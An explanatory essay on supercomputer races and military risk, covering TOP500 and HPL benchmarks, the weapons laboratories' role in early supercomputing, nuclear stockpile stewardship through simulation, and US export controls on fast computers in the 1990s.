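# Supercomputer races, military risk and the development of AI

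## What counts as a supercomputer race and how it could raise military risk

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day, with many processors working together on one problem. The field is called high-performance computing, or HPC. Scientists use these machines to simulate things they cannot easily test, such as a storm, the airflow over a wing or the inside of an exploding warhead. Since 1945 governments have treated the fastest computers as strategic assets because weapons designers and codebreakers also want them. The United States and China have each restricted exports of supercomputer hardware on national security grounds. Newspapers call the rivalry a race, and sometimes an arms race, but these terms cover several different things, some of them harmless.

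### Speed and precision

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a supercomputer's speed is the number of FLOPs it does per second (FLOP/s). A petaflop machine does 10^15 per second, and an exaflop or "exascale" machine does 10^18. A person doing one sum a second would need about 32 billion years to do what an exascale machine does in one second.

Makers often cite a supercomputer's theoretical peak, which is calculated from the number of operations its chips could complete in each tick of their clocks. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, likens this peak to a speed of light for a given machine. LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the ranking, has 13,789,440 processor cores that tick 1.55 billion times a second, and its stated peak of 2.736 exaflops implies 128 operations per core per tick.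 Real programs fall short of the peak, partly because cores spend time waiting for data.

The TOP500 therefore ranks machines by a measured speed, on a test called High-Performance Linpack, or HPL. The test program solves a dense system of n linear equations with n unknowns, "dense" meaning that nearly every unknown appears in every equation. It uses a textbook method, LU factorisation, which rewrites the grid of coefficients as the product of two triangular grids, from which the unknowns follow one after another. This takes about (2/3)n³ operations, so twice as many unknowns mean eight times the work. Operators choose the n that suits their machine, usually one that nearly fills its memory, and divide the number of operations by the time t in seconds:

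speed ≈ (2/3)n³ / t

The rules also fix the precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) the computer uses for each number. HPL requires double precision, or FP64, which uses 64 bits and can store about 16 decimal digits. Most AI work uses 16 bits or fewer. One common 16-bit format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it cannot hold the number 257, and adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding. A simulation that adds up millions of tiny changes can lose them this way. Scientists usually treat FP64 as the standard because it makes accurate and robust results easier to get, according to *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024).

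Because the AI market is so large, makers of graphics processors (GPUs), the usual kind of accelerator chip, now give more of each chip to low-precision arithmetic and less to FP64, according to *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (2025). Nvidia, the leading maker, has turned to emulation, which combines many low-precision operations to reproduce an FP64 result, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). HPL's rules bar emulation that relies on integer arithmetic, so a machine may do useful physics using a method that doesn't count towards its ranking.

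The speeds of four machines give an idea of scale. Tianhe-2's speed comes from MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark*, TaihuLight's from a chart by Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2026), and the other two from TOP500 (2026).

| Machine | Country | Took first place | HPL speed | Multiple of Tianhe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | China | 2013 | 33.86 petaflops | 1 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | China | 2016 | 93 petaflops | 2.7 |
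| El Capitan | United States | 2024 | 1.809 exaflops | 53 |
| LineShine | China | June 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | 65 |

### What the TOP500 leaves out

The TOP500 has appeared twice a year since 1993, and no other public record of computing power goes back so far in such a consistent form. But the record is narrow, and TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* acknowledges that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance. On HPCG, a companion test that imitates the more irregular data traffic of scientific programs, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, 1% of its HPL speed. The Register (2013) quoted researchers who warned that designing for a good HPL score can lead to choices that are wrong for real applications.

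HPL is an even worse guide to AI performance. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are fairly close on HPL, at 561 and 442 petaflops, but Eagle's theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic is nearly seven times Fugaku's (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). A newer test, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work. It does most of the factorisation in low precision and then refines the answer step by step (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*). LineShine, first on HPL, is fourth on HPL-MxP. One weakness of HPL-MxP is that halving the precision of the main step roughly doubles the score for the same mathematical problem (Lockwood, *HPL MxP*). The rules now require at least 16 bits.

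The list also leaves out machines whose owners never submit them. Submission is voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to take a costly system off paying work for a test that would also reveal details of it to competitors. Pilz and colleagues estimated that in March 2025 El Capitan had 22% of the AI performance of Colossus, a machine owned by the AI company xAI. The gap between the list and the industry has widened since. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

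China is the other large gap in the TOP500 list. It had 228 systems on the list in November 2019, against 117 for the United States, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), a polemical Swedish article. By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 American ones, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). This drop is not evidence that Chinese computing power fell, because Chinese operators had stopped submitting their best machines. Accounts of when they stopped range from about 2021 to 2023.

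### Three meanings of "race"

Competition for rank is the mildest thing people call a supercomputer race. A laboratory or government wants first place and the headlines that come with it. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S.* (2026) said some people view the TOP500 list as a measure of a nation's technological prowess, and Fox Business' *Computer wars heat up as Chinese supercomputer tops all US machines* used the language of war in its headline. But slipping to second place did not change the work that El Capitan did.

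Funded national programmes are more serious because they commit money and staff to a target for years. President Obama's executive order of July 2015 made an exascale machine a national goal, and China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–30 calls for more high-performance computing. Two countries can run such programmes without either driving the other, for example because each wants bigger computers for weather forecasting.

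In an arms race in the strict sense, each side builds because the other does. The test is whether the United States would have built a given machine later, smaller or not at all if China had not built its own, and vice versa. Speeches and budget requests that mention the rival are weak evidence, because any agency that wants money has a reason to cite foreign competition. A change in a programme's size or deadline soon after a rival's machine appears is better evidence, and internal papers that attribute the change to that machine are better still. If a laboratory replaces an ageing machine on its usual schedule, the strict sense does not apply, regardless of how the press covers it.

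### The security dilemma and five ways to military risk

An arms race can happen even when no state wants a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose a country fears invasion and moves 200 tanks to its border, purely for defence. Its neighbour cannot be sure the tanks are defensive, so it moves 200 of its own to the border. The first country's attempt to protect itself has left it worse off, because it now faces more tanks than before.

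Supercomputers are prone to this problem because they are dual-use, meaning that the same hardware has civilian and military uses. If one government buys a machine to check that its old warheads still work, other governments may suspect it is for designing new ones. This suspicion matters only if supercomputers affect military danger, which they could plausibly do in five ways.

Faster supercomputers could raise military risk most directly by helping states build better weapons. Designers can try many variants in simulation before they build one, and for nuclear warheads, simulations replace test explosions. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer, but race not geared for AI work* (2026) notes that the US government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear stockpile. In February 2015, the US Commerce Department linked Tianhe-2 to "nuclear explosive activities".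 El Capitan's role is public, while Tianhe-2's is an accusation, but neither case shows how much the extra speed matters. A weapon in service that could not have been designed on slower computers would be strong evidence of a military gain. The claim that speed brings such a gain would look weak if states produced comparable weapons on far slower machines. A real gain could also lower the danger, since a government that trusts its simulations has less reason to resume nuclear tests.

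Intelligence and codebreaking are harder to judge because the agencies involved publish so little. A 56-bit key, the length used in an American encryption standard of the 1970s, has about 7 × 10^16 possible values. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would run through them all in less than a tenth of a second, but would need some ten trillion years for a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10^38 values. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would take longer in both cases, because testing one key takes many operations. So raw speed does not break well-made modern codes, though it may still help against short keys or flawed software, and in sifting large volumes of intercepted messages. Declassified records of a code broken because of a faster machine would support the claim that speed matters. Records in which the breakthrough came from a stolen key, a careless operator or better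 mathematics would count against it. A lack of records is weak evidence either way. HPL rank is also a poor guide here, because codebreaking mostly does not use floating-point arithmetic.

A government may also misjudge its rival. If it overrates the other side's computers, it may rush its own programme, and if it underrates them, it may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The TOP500 list leaves room for both errors. China is widely thought to have run two unlisted exascale machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, well before LineShine, and outsiders learned of them from papers entered for a scientific prize, as Tom's Hardware recounted. Published figures can also mislead. China's industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, while all 500 machines on the November list together reach under 20 exaflops. The two numbers measure different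 things, as Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world, leads two global benchmarks* (2026) acknowledged, but a hurried official could easily compare them. Proving that such errors are a real danger would require an official estimate that later turned out wrong and a military or spending decision that relied on it. There is already some evidence against the danger, because specialists abroad knew about the unlisted machines, so the omission may have misled few people who mattered.

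The fourth possibility is faster progress in AI, which would raise military risk only if two links held. First, government supercomputer programmes would have to speed up AI by paying for chips, training people or running models. Second, more capable AI would have to make war likelier or worse, for instance because armed forces hand it decisions too early, or because an AI capability race (a contest to build the most capable systems first) leads developers to skimp on safety. Evidence for the first link would be a leading model, or a chip essential to one, that would not exist without a public supercomputing programme. Ownership figures are evidence against that link, at least for recent years. Pilz and colleagues found that companies held less than 40% of the AI supercomputer performance in their data in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Their data cover only 10–20% of such capacity worldwide,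 but they consider the shift robust. A public programme could still have mattered early on and then fallen behind.

Finally, states could come into conflict over the machines or the supply of parts. In April 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling processors to Chinese supercomputer centres. China retaliated that August by requiring licences for exports of its own supercomputer hardware, which stayed within trade law. Threats of force over chip factories, military plans to seize or destroy them, or sabotage of a computing centre would show that such a dispute had become military. If the other side responded to a long run of bans only with lawsuits, smuggling and home-made chips, that would suggest governments can keep these disputes commercial.

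### Stevens's case for prestige and trade

Some analysts doubt that the military framing fits at all. Tim Stevens, editor of the journal *Sovereign Data*, set out this view in the September 2015 brief *High performance computing in US-China relations*. Writers had by then called the rivalry an arms race for at least a decade, and the White House rejected the term. Stevens proposed treating it as part of a wider economic and political competition, in which the real prize might be "international bragging rights". He observed that both governments justified their spending by citing economic competitiveness, and that few leaders could resist a chance to show off technological strength. He compared supercomputers with the nuclear arsenals of France and Britain, which those countries keep partly for status.

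Stevens's details on Tianhe-2 support his argument. The city government of Guangzhou had paid for most of it. In June 2014 its 120 clients were using 34% of its capacity, and users complained of poor software. These facts suggest that national survival did not depend on the machine, although a count of clients might not reveal secret military work. China also had no long-term national programme for exascale computing in 2015, which would be surprising if it were matching its rival step by step. Experts who spoke to Reuters eleven years later saw LineShine's first place as a bid for recognition of Chinese chip design, much as Stevens would have.

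The brief is short and contains slips, such as having Obama refer to Tianhe-2 in a 2011 speech, two years before the machine entered the ranking. The comparison with France and Britain also supports Stevens's argument less than it seems to. Their warheads may be status symbols, but they are also working weapons that an adversary has to plan for, whatever the motive behind them. Nor can prestige alone explain OceanLight and Tianhe-3, because a government that cared only about rank would have entered both machines and taken the title years earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, said Chinese researchers had told him they were not permitted to submit, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. Fear of further trade sanctions would explain that as well as military secrecy would, so the economic half of Stevens's argument holds up better than the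 half about prestige.

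## Computing for nuclear weapons, from 1945 to stockpile stewardship

The buyers of the first supercomputers wanted them for designing bombs, so prestige explains little about these machines. The scientists behind the atomic bombs of 1945 had used desk calculators and punched-card machines, but the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a fusion reaction, needed much more arithmetic. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann therefore arranged for two scientists from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had built the wartime bombs, to use the US Army's new electronic computer, ENIAC. Their hydrogen bomb simulation was the first program ENIAC ran, and its starting values filled a million punched cards. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells this story in a 1991 study, included in *Knowing Machines*, of how two weapons laboratories influenced the computer industry.

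### The laboratories as first customers

Von Neumann intended his next computer, at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, for the kind of calculation weapons designers needed. Los Alamos built its own version, MANIAC, which started work in 1952. The National Academies' *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) lists it among the first computers at the weapons laboratories. IBM was slow to enter digital computing, and enthusiasts inside the company argued for it by citing military demand. They named their first such machine the Defense Calculator, and in March 1953 Los Alamos became the first outside customer to receive one.

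A second weapons laboratory, Livermore in California, opened in September 1952, and its designers soon estimated that they needed 100 times the power of any existing computer. Remington Rand won the contract for this machine, LARC, with a bid of $2.85 million. The company spent $19 million developing it, but LARC was only about twice as fast as a standard IBM product. IBM had meanwhile offered Los Alamos a computer, Stretch, at below cost, and eight of the laboratory's staff worked full time on the design. Stretch also lost money and missed its speed targets. In *Supercomputers*, the computer engineer Gordon Bell (2015) credits demand for these two machines with creating the supercomputer as a class and a market. IBM sold eight Stretch computers, of which four went to nuclear research centres in the United States, Britain and France, two to other military research bodies, one to the codebreakers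 of the National Security Agency and one to the US Weather Bureau.

The Control Data 6600 of 1964, whose chief designer was Seymour Cray, was the first supercomputer to succeed both technically and commercially. Its development costs threatened to overwhelm the young company, so Livermore bought one while it was, in one insider's words, "still a small bit of junk". Cray later founded his own firm and lent its first machine, the Cray-1, to Los Alamos free for six months, because government rules kept the laboratory from buying a computer that had not passed its checks. The two laboratories bought about ten of their preferred machine in each generation. By the late 1980s this was a small part of the market, since Cray's firm had installed at least 147 of its X-MP model alone.

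According to *Purchasing Power* (Cameron, 2017), Los Alamos's search for a new supercomputer in the mid-1960s became a contentious negotiation between computing experts and users, who had different ideas about computing and its place at the laboratory.

MacKenzie judged that without the two laboratories, the industry would have put much less emphasis on floating-point speed, which is what the TOP500 measures today. He admitted that nobody can test this, because there is no history without weapons laboratories to compare with. According to the abstract of his original paper, *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, the laboratories did much to define what a supercomputer is but, paradoxically, had little effect on the details of its design.

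The STAR-100, which Control Data designed for Livermore, helps explain why. Livermore's weapons programs were secret, so the laboratory gave the engineers a declassified sample. The STAR-100 ran this sample seven times as fast as the earlier Control Data 7600 did, and the contract required only five times. But the sample contained no branches, where a program's next step depends on an earlier result, and real weapons programs had many. Only 12 of Livermore's several hundred weapons programs ran successfully on the STAR-100. Critics of HPL make a similar complaint about designing for a test.

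Little in this history looks like an arms race in the strict sense. American supercomputer makers faced no real foreign competition from the late 1960s until the Japanese entered the market in the 1980s, but their machines kept getting faster. The Cold War explains why the United States had weapons laboratories, but their most immediate rivals were each other. MacKenzie found that each felt it had to keep advancing its weapons designs or the other would overtake it. One insider told him that most new designs came from what technology made possible, and that the armed forces sometimes had to be persuaded that they wanted them.

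### From a first bomb to an ageing stockpile

A country can build its first fission weapon without a digital computer, as the United States, the Soviet Union and China all did. The Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that the next several generations of American bombs also worked, although their designers' computers were less powerful than the first programmable calculator.

Opponents of supercomputer exports accepted this point but argued that computers could replace tests. Wisconsin Academy Review's *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990) cited figures from the US Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories. Designers needed about 180 physical tests to develop the conventional explosive in a warhead in 1955, but fewer than five by 1990. The department also used a Cray to correctly calculate, in 20 minutes, the power of the Manhattan Project's bomb, which scientists in the 1940s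 could not determine without a test.

These figures overstate how much a Cray would help a newcomer. The first comparison attributes to computers everything that designers learned in 35 years, and the second presumably used American programs that decades of tests had helped to correct. Jack Worlton had already challenged such beliefs in a June 1990 report, *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons*. People who favoured the exports also pointed out that the first bombs were older than the supercomputer, which is a good argument about first bombs but a weak one about later warheads.

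A thermonuclear warhead, the modern form of the hydrogen bomb, is harder to design than a fission bomb. A shortage of computing was one reason the United States did not test a thermonuclear device until 1952. But the computers of the early 1950s did only thousands of operations per second. By 2001, a $700 desktop computer was at least as powerful as the supercomputers of the late 1980s, and therefore much faster than the machines of the early 1950s.

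Refining a warhead takes much more computing than making a crude one, because small changes matter and the designer has to represent them. The usual method is to divide the object into a grid of cells and calculate how quantities such as pressure change in each cell, one short step of time after another. If the grid has s divisions along each side and d dimensions, and each cell needs c operations, then:

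operations per time step = s^d × c

MacKenzie's figures for typical weapons programs show how fast this grows.

| | Early 1960s, two dimensions | About 1990, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions per side | 50 | 50 |
| Cells | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Quantities per cell | 15 | 200 |
| Operations per cell | 200 | 20,000 |
| Numbers in memory | 37,500 | 25 million |
| Operations per time step | 500,000 | 2.5 billion |

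Each step of the later program needs 5,000 times as many operations and takes about two and a half seconds on a late-1980s supercomputer. Doubling the number of divisions along each of three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. A finer grid usually needs shorter time steps too, so the total computation grows about sixteenfold.

Designers adjust their programs to suit the machine, so these numbers do not show how much computing a design requires. MacKenzie observed that computers became much faster but the length of a typical run hardly changed, because people still wanted big jobs to finish overnight or over a weekend. In the late 1980s, a single weapon design at Los Alamos took about 1,000 hours on a Cray, and one at Livermore took considerably more.

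The military gains were clearest early on. Stretch could hold an entire two-dimensional weapons program in memory, which let designers rework and retest weapons within a single test series in 1962. Later improvements were smaller. The weapons of the 1970s were about twice as good as those of the 1960s, and by the late 1980s designers struggled to gain even 10%.

US estimates from the late 1990s give a rough idea of the computing speed needed to study changes to a warhead design. They are in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the unit used for American export limits at the time. Machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for two-dimensional studies of modest changes to warheads that a country had already tested, though it was unclear exactly how useful. Judging a major change without a test would require a full three-dimensional model, which needed a million MTOPS (about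 a trillion operations per second) or more.

In February 2000, the Senate Armed Services Committee was considering the effects of lifting US export controls on computers rated between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (2000) covered desktop PCs and clusters of ordinary commercial computers as well as supercomputers. By then, the hardware for simpler work was hard to distinguish from office equipment.

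Maintaining an old stockpile without testing it belongs at the top of this scale, alongside major design changes. Parts age, some of the original materials are no longer sold, and manufacturing methods change, so a refurbished warhead may differ in small ways from the one that passed its test decades ago. To find out whether the differences matter, scientists need a three-dimensional model they can trust.

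### Why speed is not enough

Trust in a model comes mainly from comparing it with real explosions. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), the programs behind the current US stockpile still rely heavily on data from underground tests. Designers calibrated each program until its answers agreed with the measurements. It then worked well for small departures from the tested weapon, but could fail if the weapon's design, manufacturing process or even age changed, just as a curve fitted to five points can be badly wrong beyond the last one.

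States have very different amounts of nuclear test data. By the usual counts, the United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests, the Soviet Union about 700, France about 200, Britain and China about 45 each, and North Korea six. The same computer is therefore more useful to American designers than to North Korean ones, even if both run it equally well. In the late 1990s the US Department of Energy judged that China would need fast computers more than any other country if it gave up testing. But China had far fewer test results than the United States to check its simulations against, so it had less reason to trust them.

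The need for test data also made the laboratories cautious about new kinds of computer. A radically different machine might need new algorithms, and Livermore staff told MacKenzie that these would have to be checked with more nuclear tests. This may be why the laboratories did not lead the 1980s move to massively parallel machines, which split a job among very large numbers of processors.

Weapons design also depends on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of what designers know has never been written down in documents or equations. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they suggested, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and making them again would be more like inventing than copying. If they are right, running a stolen design program on a fast computer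 would help less than the computer's speed suggests.

### Stewardship after 1992

American nuclear testing declined for decades before it ended, falling from about 40 tests a year in the 1960s to around half as many by the mid-1970s. Designers increasingly used the tests to check their computer models. When the government began a voluntary moratorium in 1992, the laboratories could no longer use a test to settle doubts about a weapon. They had rarely done so, but such tests had been valuable. One confirmed that a cruise missile warhead would not work properly after a long, cold flight under a bomber's wing.

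The moratorium also ended the regular replacement of old weapons with new designs. Scientists now had to vouch for warheads that were older than anyone had planned for. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) wrote that even the choice of a new epoxy for an ageing weapon could frighten a design team. Designers returned to paper records of tests from the 1950s and 1960s and tried to interpret them with newer physics.

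The government responded with stockpile stewardship, which means keeping warheads reliable through simulation and laboratory experiments. Its computing arm, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, paid for much faster machines and the software to use them. The laboratories could no longer put off moving to massively parallel computers, and at the same time had to rewrite two-dimensional Cray programs for three dimensions.

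The first simulations were slow but useful. In 1999 Livermore simulated the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon in three dimensions, which took 492 hours on 1,000 processors, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *50 Years of Computation* (2002). The simulation showed why a test more than 20 years earlier had failed, which suggests that the model captured some of the weapon's real behavior. Simulating a complete weapon took nearly 3,000 hours, or about four months, on one of the world's fastest computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2002) said that a calculation of this size would have been impossible a year earlier.

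The laboratories sum up their confidence in a warhead with a ratio. Each stage of the weapon has to produce the right conditions for the next, and the margin is the amount by which it exceeds the minimum:

confidence ratio = margin / uncertainty

Suppose that one stage must deliver 100 units and is expected to deliver 130, a margin of 30. If the uncertainty is 10 units, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3, which is comfortable. If the uncertainty is 30, the ratio is 1, and the stage might fail. Scientists use computers to help estimate the uncertainty, running a model many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the result varies. But this works only if the model is right, and nobody knows exactly where each model stops being reliable. The National Academies reported that all recent assessments had found high ratios for the stockpile.

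### Simulation and the test ban

The main argument that this work lowers military risk is that it removes a reason to test. Nuclear tests are public shows of strength that can provoke other states. Pakistan tested in May 1998, about two weeks after India did. A state that can check its weapons on a computer can avoid starting such a sequence and can also accept the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

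When the National Academies reported in 2023, the United States had gone three decades without a nuclear test. Simulation probably made the moratorium easier to keep, because any president would have faced strong pressure to test again if the laboratories had been unable to vouch for the warheads. Diplomacy and public opinion also discouraged testing.

Critics worry that the same tools allow weapons to change or spread unnoticed. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that proliferation could take "a more insidious route", in which a country built an arsenal without exploding a bomb. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes this as a fear of "virtual" testing by states such as Iraq and North Korea.

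For countries new to nuclear weapons, the evidence since then mostly goes against Glenn's warning. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested, although by then each could have bought computers far faster than those the early bomb designers used. They may have tested partly to make a political point, so their tests don't prove that simulation would have been inadequate. Israel fits the warning best, because it probably has nuclear weapons and has never acknowledged a test. But it is thought to have built its first weapons in the 1960s, before Cray supercomputers were available.

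The worry is more serious for countries with long test records. The United States converted its B61 bomb to strike targets underground by putting an existing nuclear package in a new case. Los Alamos then ran 23,000 simulations to assess the weapon's reliability and checked the results against a small number of drop tests. By 2002 some weapons specialists were arguing that the country could introduce a new low-yield weapon of this type without a nuclear test if it stayed close to successfully tested designs. Most experts outside the government doubted that such a weapon would penetrate deeply enough or contain its fallout.

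Simulation probably lets experienced nuclear states make modest changes to their weapons without nuclear testing, but it does not let them design new ones from scratch. The B61 conversion does not prove that computing speed produced a new weapon, because simulation mainly saved time and reduced the number of destructive trials. Modest changes that other states cannot see could still worsen the security dilemma.

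### El Capitan and the demand for more

El Capitan, the fastest American machine, was built for stockpile stewardship. It is at Livermore and belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads. On the HPL benchmark, it is more than 100,000 times as fast as the leading stewardship computer of 2001. Before it was finished, the National Academies concluded that it would not be enough for this work.

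In 2023 the committee described single calculations that would take weeks or months even on an exascale system. A much faster machine would let scientists repeat such runs, explore alternatives and narrow the uncertainties. The committee also found that exascale computers could not reliably predict the behaviour of the conventional explosive that sets off a warhead, let alone the nuclear stages that follow. Designers still use simplified models based on experiments. The laboratories also have trouble buying suitable chips now that the market serves AI.

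There are good physical reasons for these demands, but they have no obvious limit. The biggest runs took months in 2001 and may still take months on machines 100,000 times faster, much as the designers MacKenzie described filled every new computer overnight. The committee wrote that the answer to "How much is enough?" depends on the goal of the simulation. It also relied partly on briefings and requirements from the laboratories, which would receive the new machines. Its finding that more speed would be useful is convincing, but different evidence would be needed to show that the present stockpile would become unreliable without it, particularly when the confidence ratios are high.

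According to the findings, computers are expected to help with the upkeep of old weapons, the rapid development of new ways to deliver warheads, and any new military capabilities that the government may require. This gives foreign governments some reason to doubt that stewardship is only maintenance.

One finding goes further and calls leadership in computing "an important element of deterrence". If that is right, the United States lost some of its deterrent when China's LineShine overtook El Capitan, even though every American warhead remained as reliable as before. A country's technical skill might well impress an adversary, but the threat the adversary faces comes from working weapons. Treating the lead itself as a deterrent would give each side a military reason to try to outdo the other's fastest machine, even if its own scientists didn't need the extra speed.

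## Export limits on fast computers in the 1990s and 2000s

If fast computers help a country improve its warheads, its rivals have a reason to stop it from getting them. From the 1980s the United States tried to do this by requiring exporters to get a licence for computers above a set speed, even for civilian buyers such as weather offices.

### Putting a number on speed

The system grew out of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Members could block each other's sales, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a briefing for the US Congress. Supercomputers became a separate concern in the mid-1970s, when Seymour Cray's firm began to sell them. By the early 1980s Japan could make them too, so in 1984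 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Johnston judged that this worked until the mid- to late 1980s. Supercomputers were few, very large and dependent on the maker's support for years, so a country could not easily acquire and run one in secret.

The embargo may have held the Soviet bloc back. In 1991 American and Russian scientists reported that Russian manufacturers could not yet match the Intel 386, a chip then found in most American desktops. But the Soviet economy was also bad at making many goods that were not embargoed, so the embargo may not have been the main cause of the lag.

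Officials compared computers of different designs using a measure called composite theoretical performance. Its unit was the MTOPS, or one million theoretical operations per second, according to Western Kentucky University's *Export Acronyms*. Exporters calculated the rating from a computer's specifications, without running a test.

In May 1992 the United States and Japan applied special controls to machines of 195 MTOPS or more. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise this figure to 2,000. Japan protested that Washington had acted alone and would accept only 1,500. The United States adopted that level in February 1994, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) changed the definition of a supercomputer. Johnston attributes the lower figure to lobbying by American arms control officials rather than to Japan's objection.

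CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives members no veto over each other's exports, so if one government refuses a sale, another member may make it.

### Three premises and how well they held

The US Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University to find out whether the controls still made sense. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tested the premises on which they rested. Two of the three authors repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), which lists the premises:

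- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them people can solve these problems badly or not at all.
- Some countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military means to work on such problems.
- High-performance computers have features that make it possible to control them.

Together these premises define a range for the licence threshold. A threshold below the speed of machines that anyone can buy is useless, and one above the speed that dangerous work requires would let machines capable of that work be exported without a licence. Once anyone can buy machines faster than dangerous work requires, no threshold avoids both problems.

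To test how much fast computers mattered, the 1995 study looked at how the US government used its own. Many national security programs ran on computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS, and many others on computers rated at 10,000 or more. As with warhead design, these figures don't show the minimum speed needed. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at only 958 MTOPS. The study judged its data good enough to "conjecture" that most national security work was already possible on computers whose export nobody could control.

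The study hardly tested whether other countries could use such computers for weapons, although the two departments had asked for this. Goodman acknowledged that the government's data were inadequate.

The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox later complained, in *High Performance Computers* (1999), that the study had no empirical evidence for this and no estimate of what enforcement would cost. The complaint was fair, but the study was right that faster machines would become widespread. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

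The 1998 study found that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. Important military uses for fast computers were easy to find, but it was much harder to find one that a country of concern would probably pursue and that limits on the computers that could still be controlled would severely delay.

### The relaxation of October 1995

President Clinton announced a new export policy in October 1995, which took effect the following January. It sorted countries into four tiers by the risk that they would misuse a computer or pass it on.

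| Tier | Countries | Licence needed above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | No limit |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland and South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

The new rules left sellers, rather than officials, to decide whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. Previously, exporting a supercomputer without a licence was usually enough to prove a violation. Now prosecutors had to show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use the computer for military purposes or weapons proliferation.

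Industry had pushed hard for looser controls. The pro-trade Council on Competitiveness blamed the remaining controls for $640 million in lost sales. The National Security Agency, once active in reviewing exports, had withdrawn from the debate by 1995, citing the health of the computer industry. A former Pentagon official said his department had made no threat assessment because nobody asked for one, though he had consulted the military's Joint Staff, which had concerns but considered the risk reasonable.

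John Arquilla of the US Naval Postgraduate School, one of the policy's more careful critics, argued in *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996) that it was unlikely to create new nuclear states but could let existing ones improve their arsenals unseen. He worried more about conventional war. By his account, the sensors and image analysis for computer-directed warfare needed 1,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, and a civilian buyer in China could now get computers in most of that range without a licence. Russia and China could build machines of only about 1,500 MTOPS themselves. Even for the fastest machines, the policy did not require precautions such as having the maker's technicians operate the computer and give the buyer only the results.

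Arquilla thought that a government should not make a rival's work easier just because it cannot stop that work. He pointed out that British limits on steam engine exports in the mid-19th century raised France's costs by more than 35%. But France responded by building its own steam engine industry, and India had recently done something similar with computers. Cray's firm applied to sell India a supercomputer in 1990, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after Indian engineers had built their own. India then marketed its machine in competition with Cray. Opponents of relaxation replied that the wait had slowed India's secret weapons work. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the refusal can at most have delayed that work.

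Officials and manufacturers answered that export control was no longer possible. Bill Archey, president of the American Electronics Association, said it was "virtually impossible to restrict the export of high performance computing", even if governments could stop some individual machines. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, called this an unhappy technological reality. Arquilla accepted much of this and supported a mixed policy, with a limit adjusted each year to keep up with the technology, more attention to software and a role for Congress.

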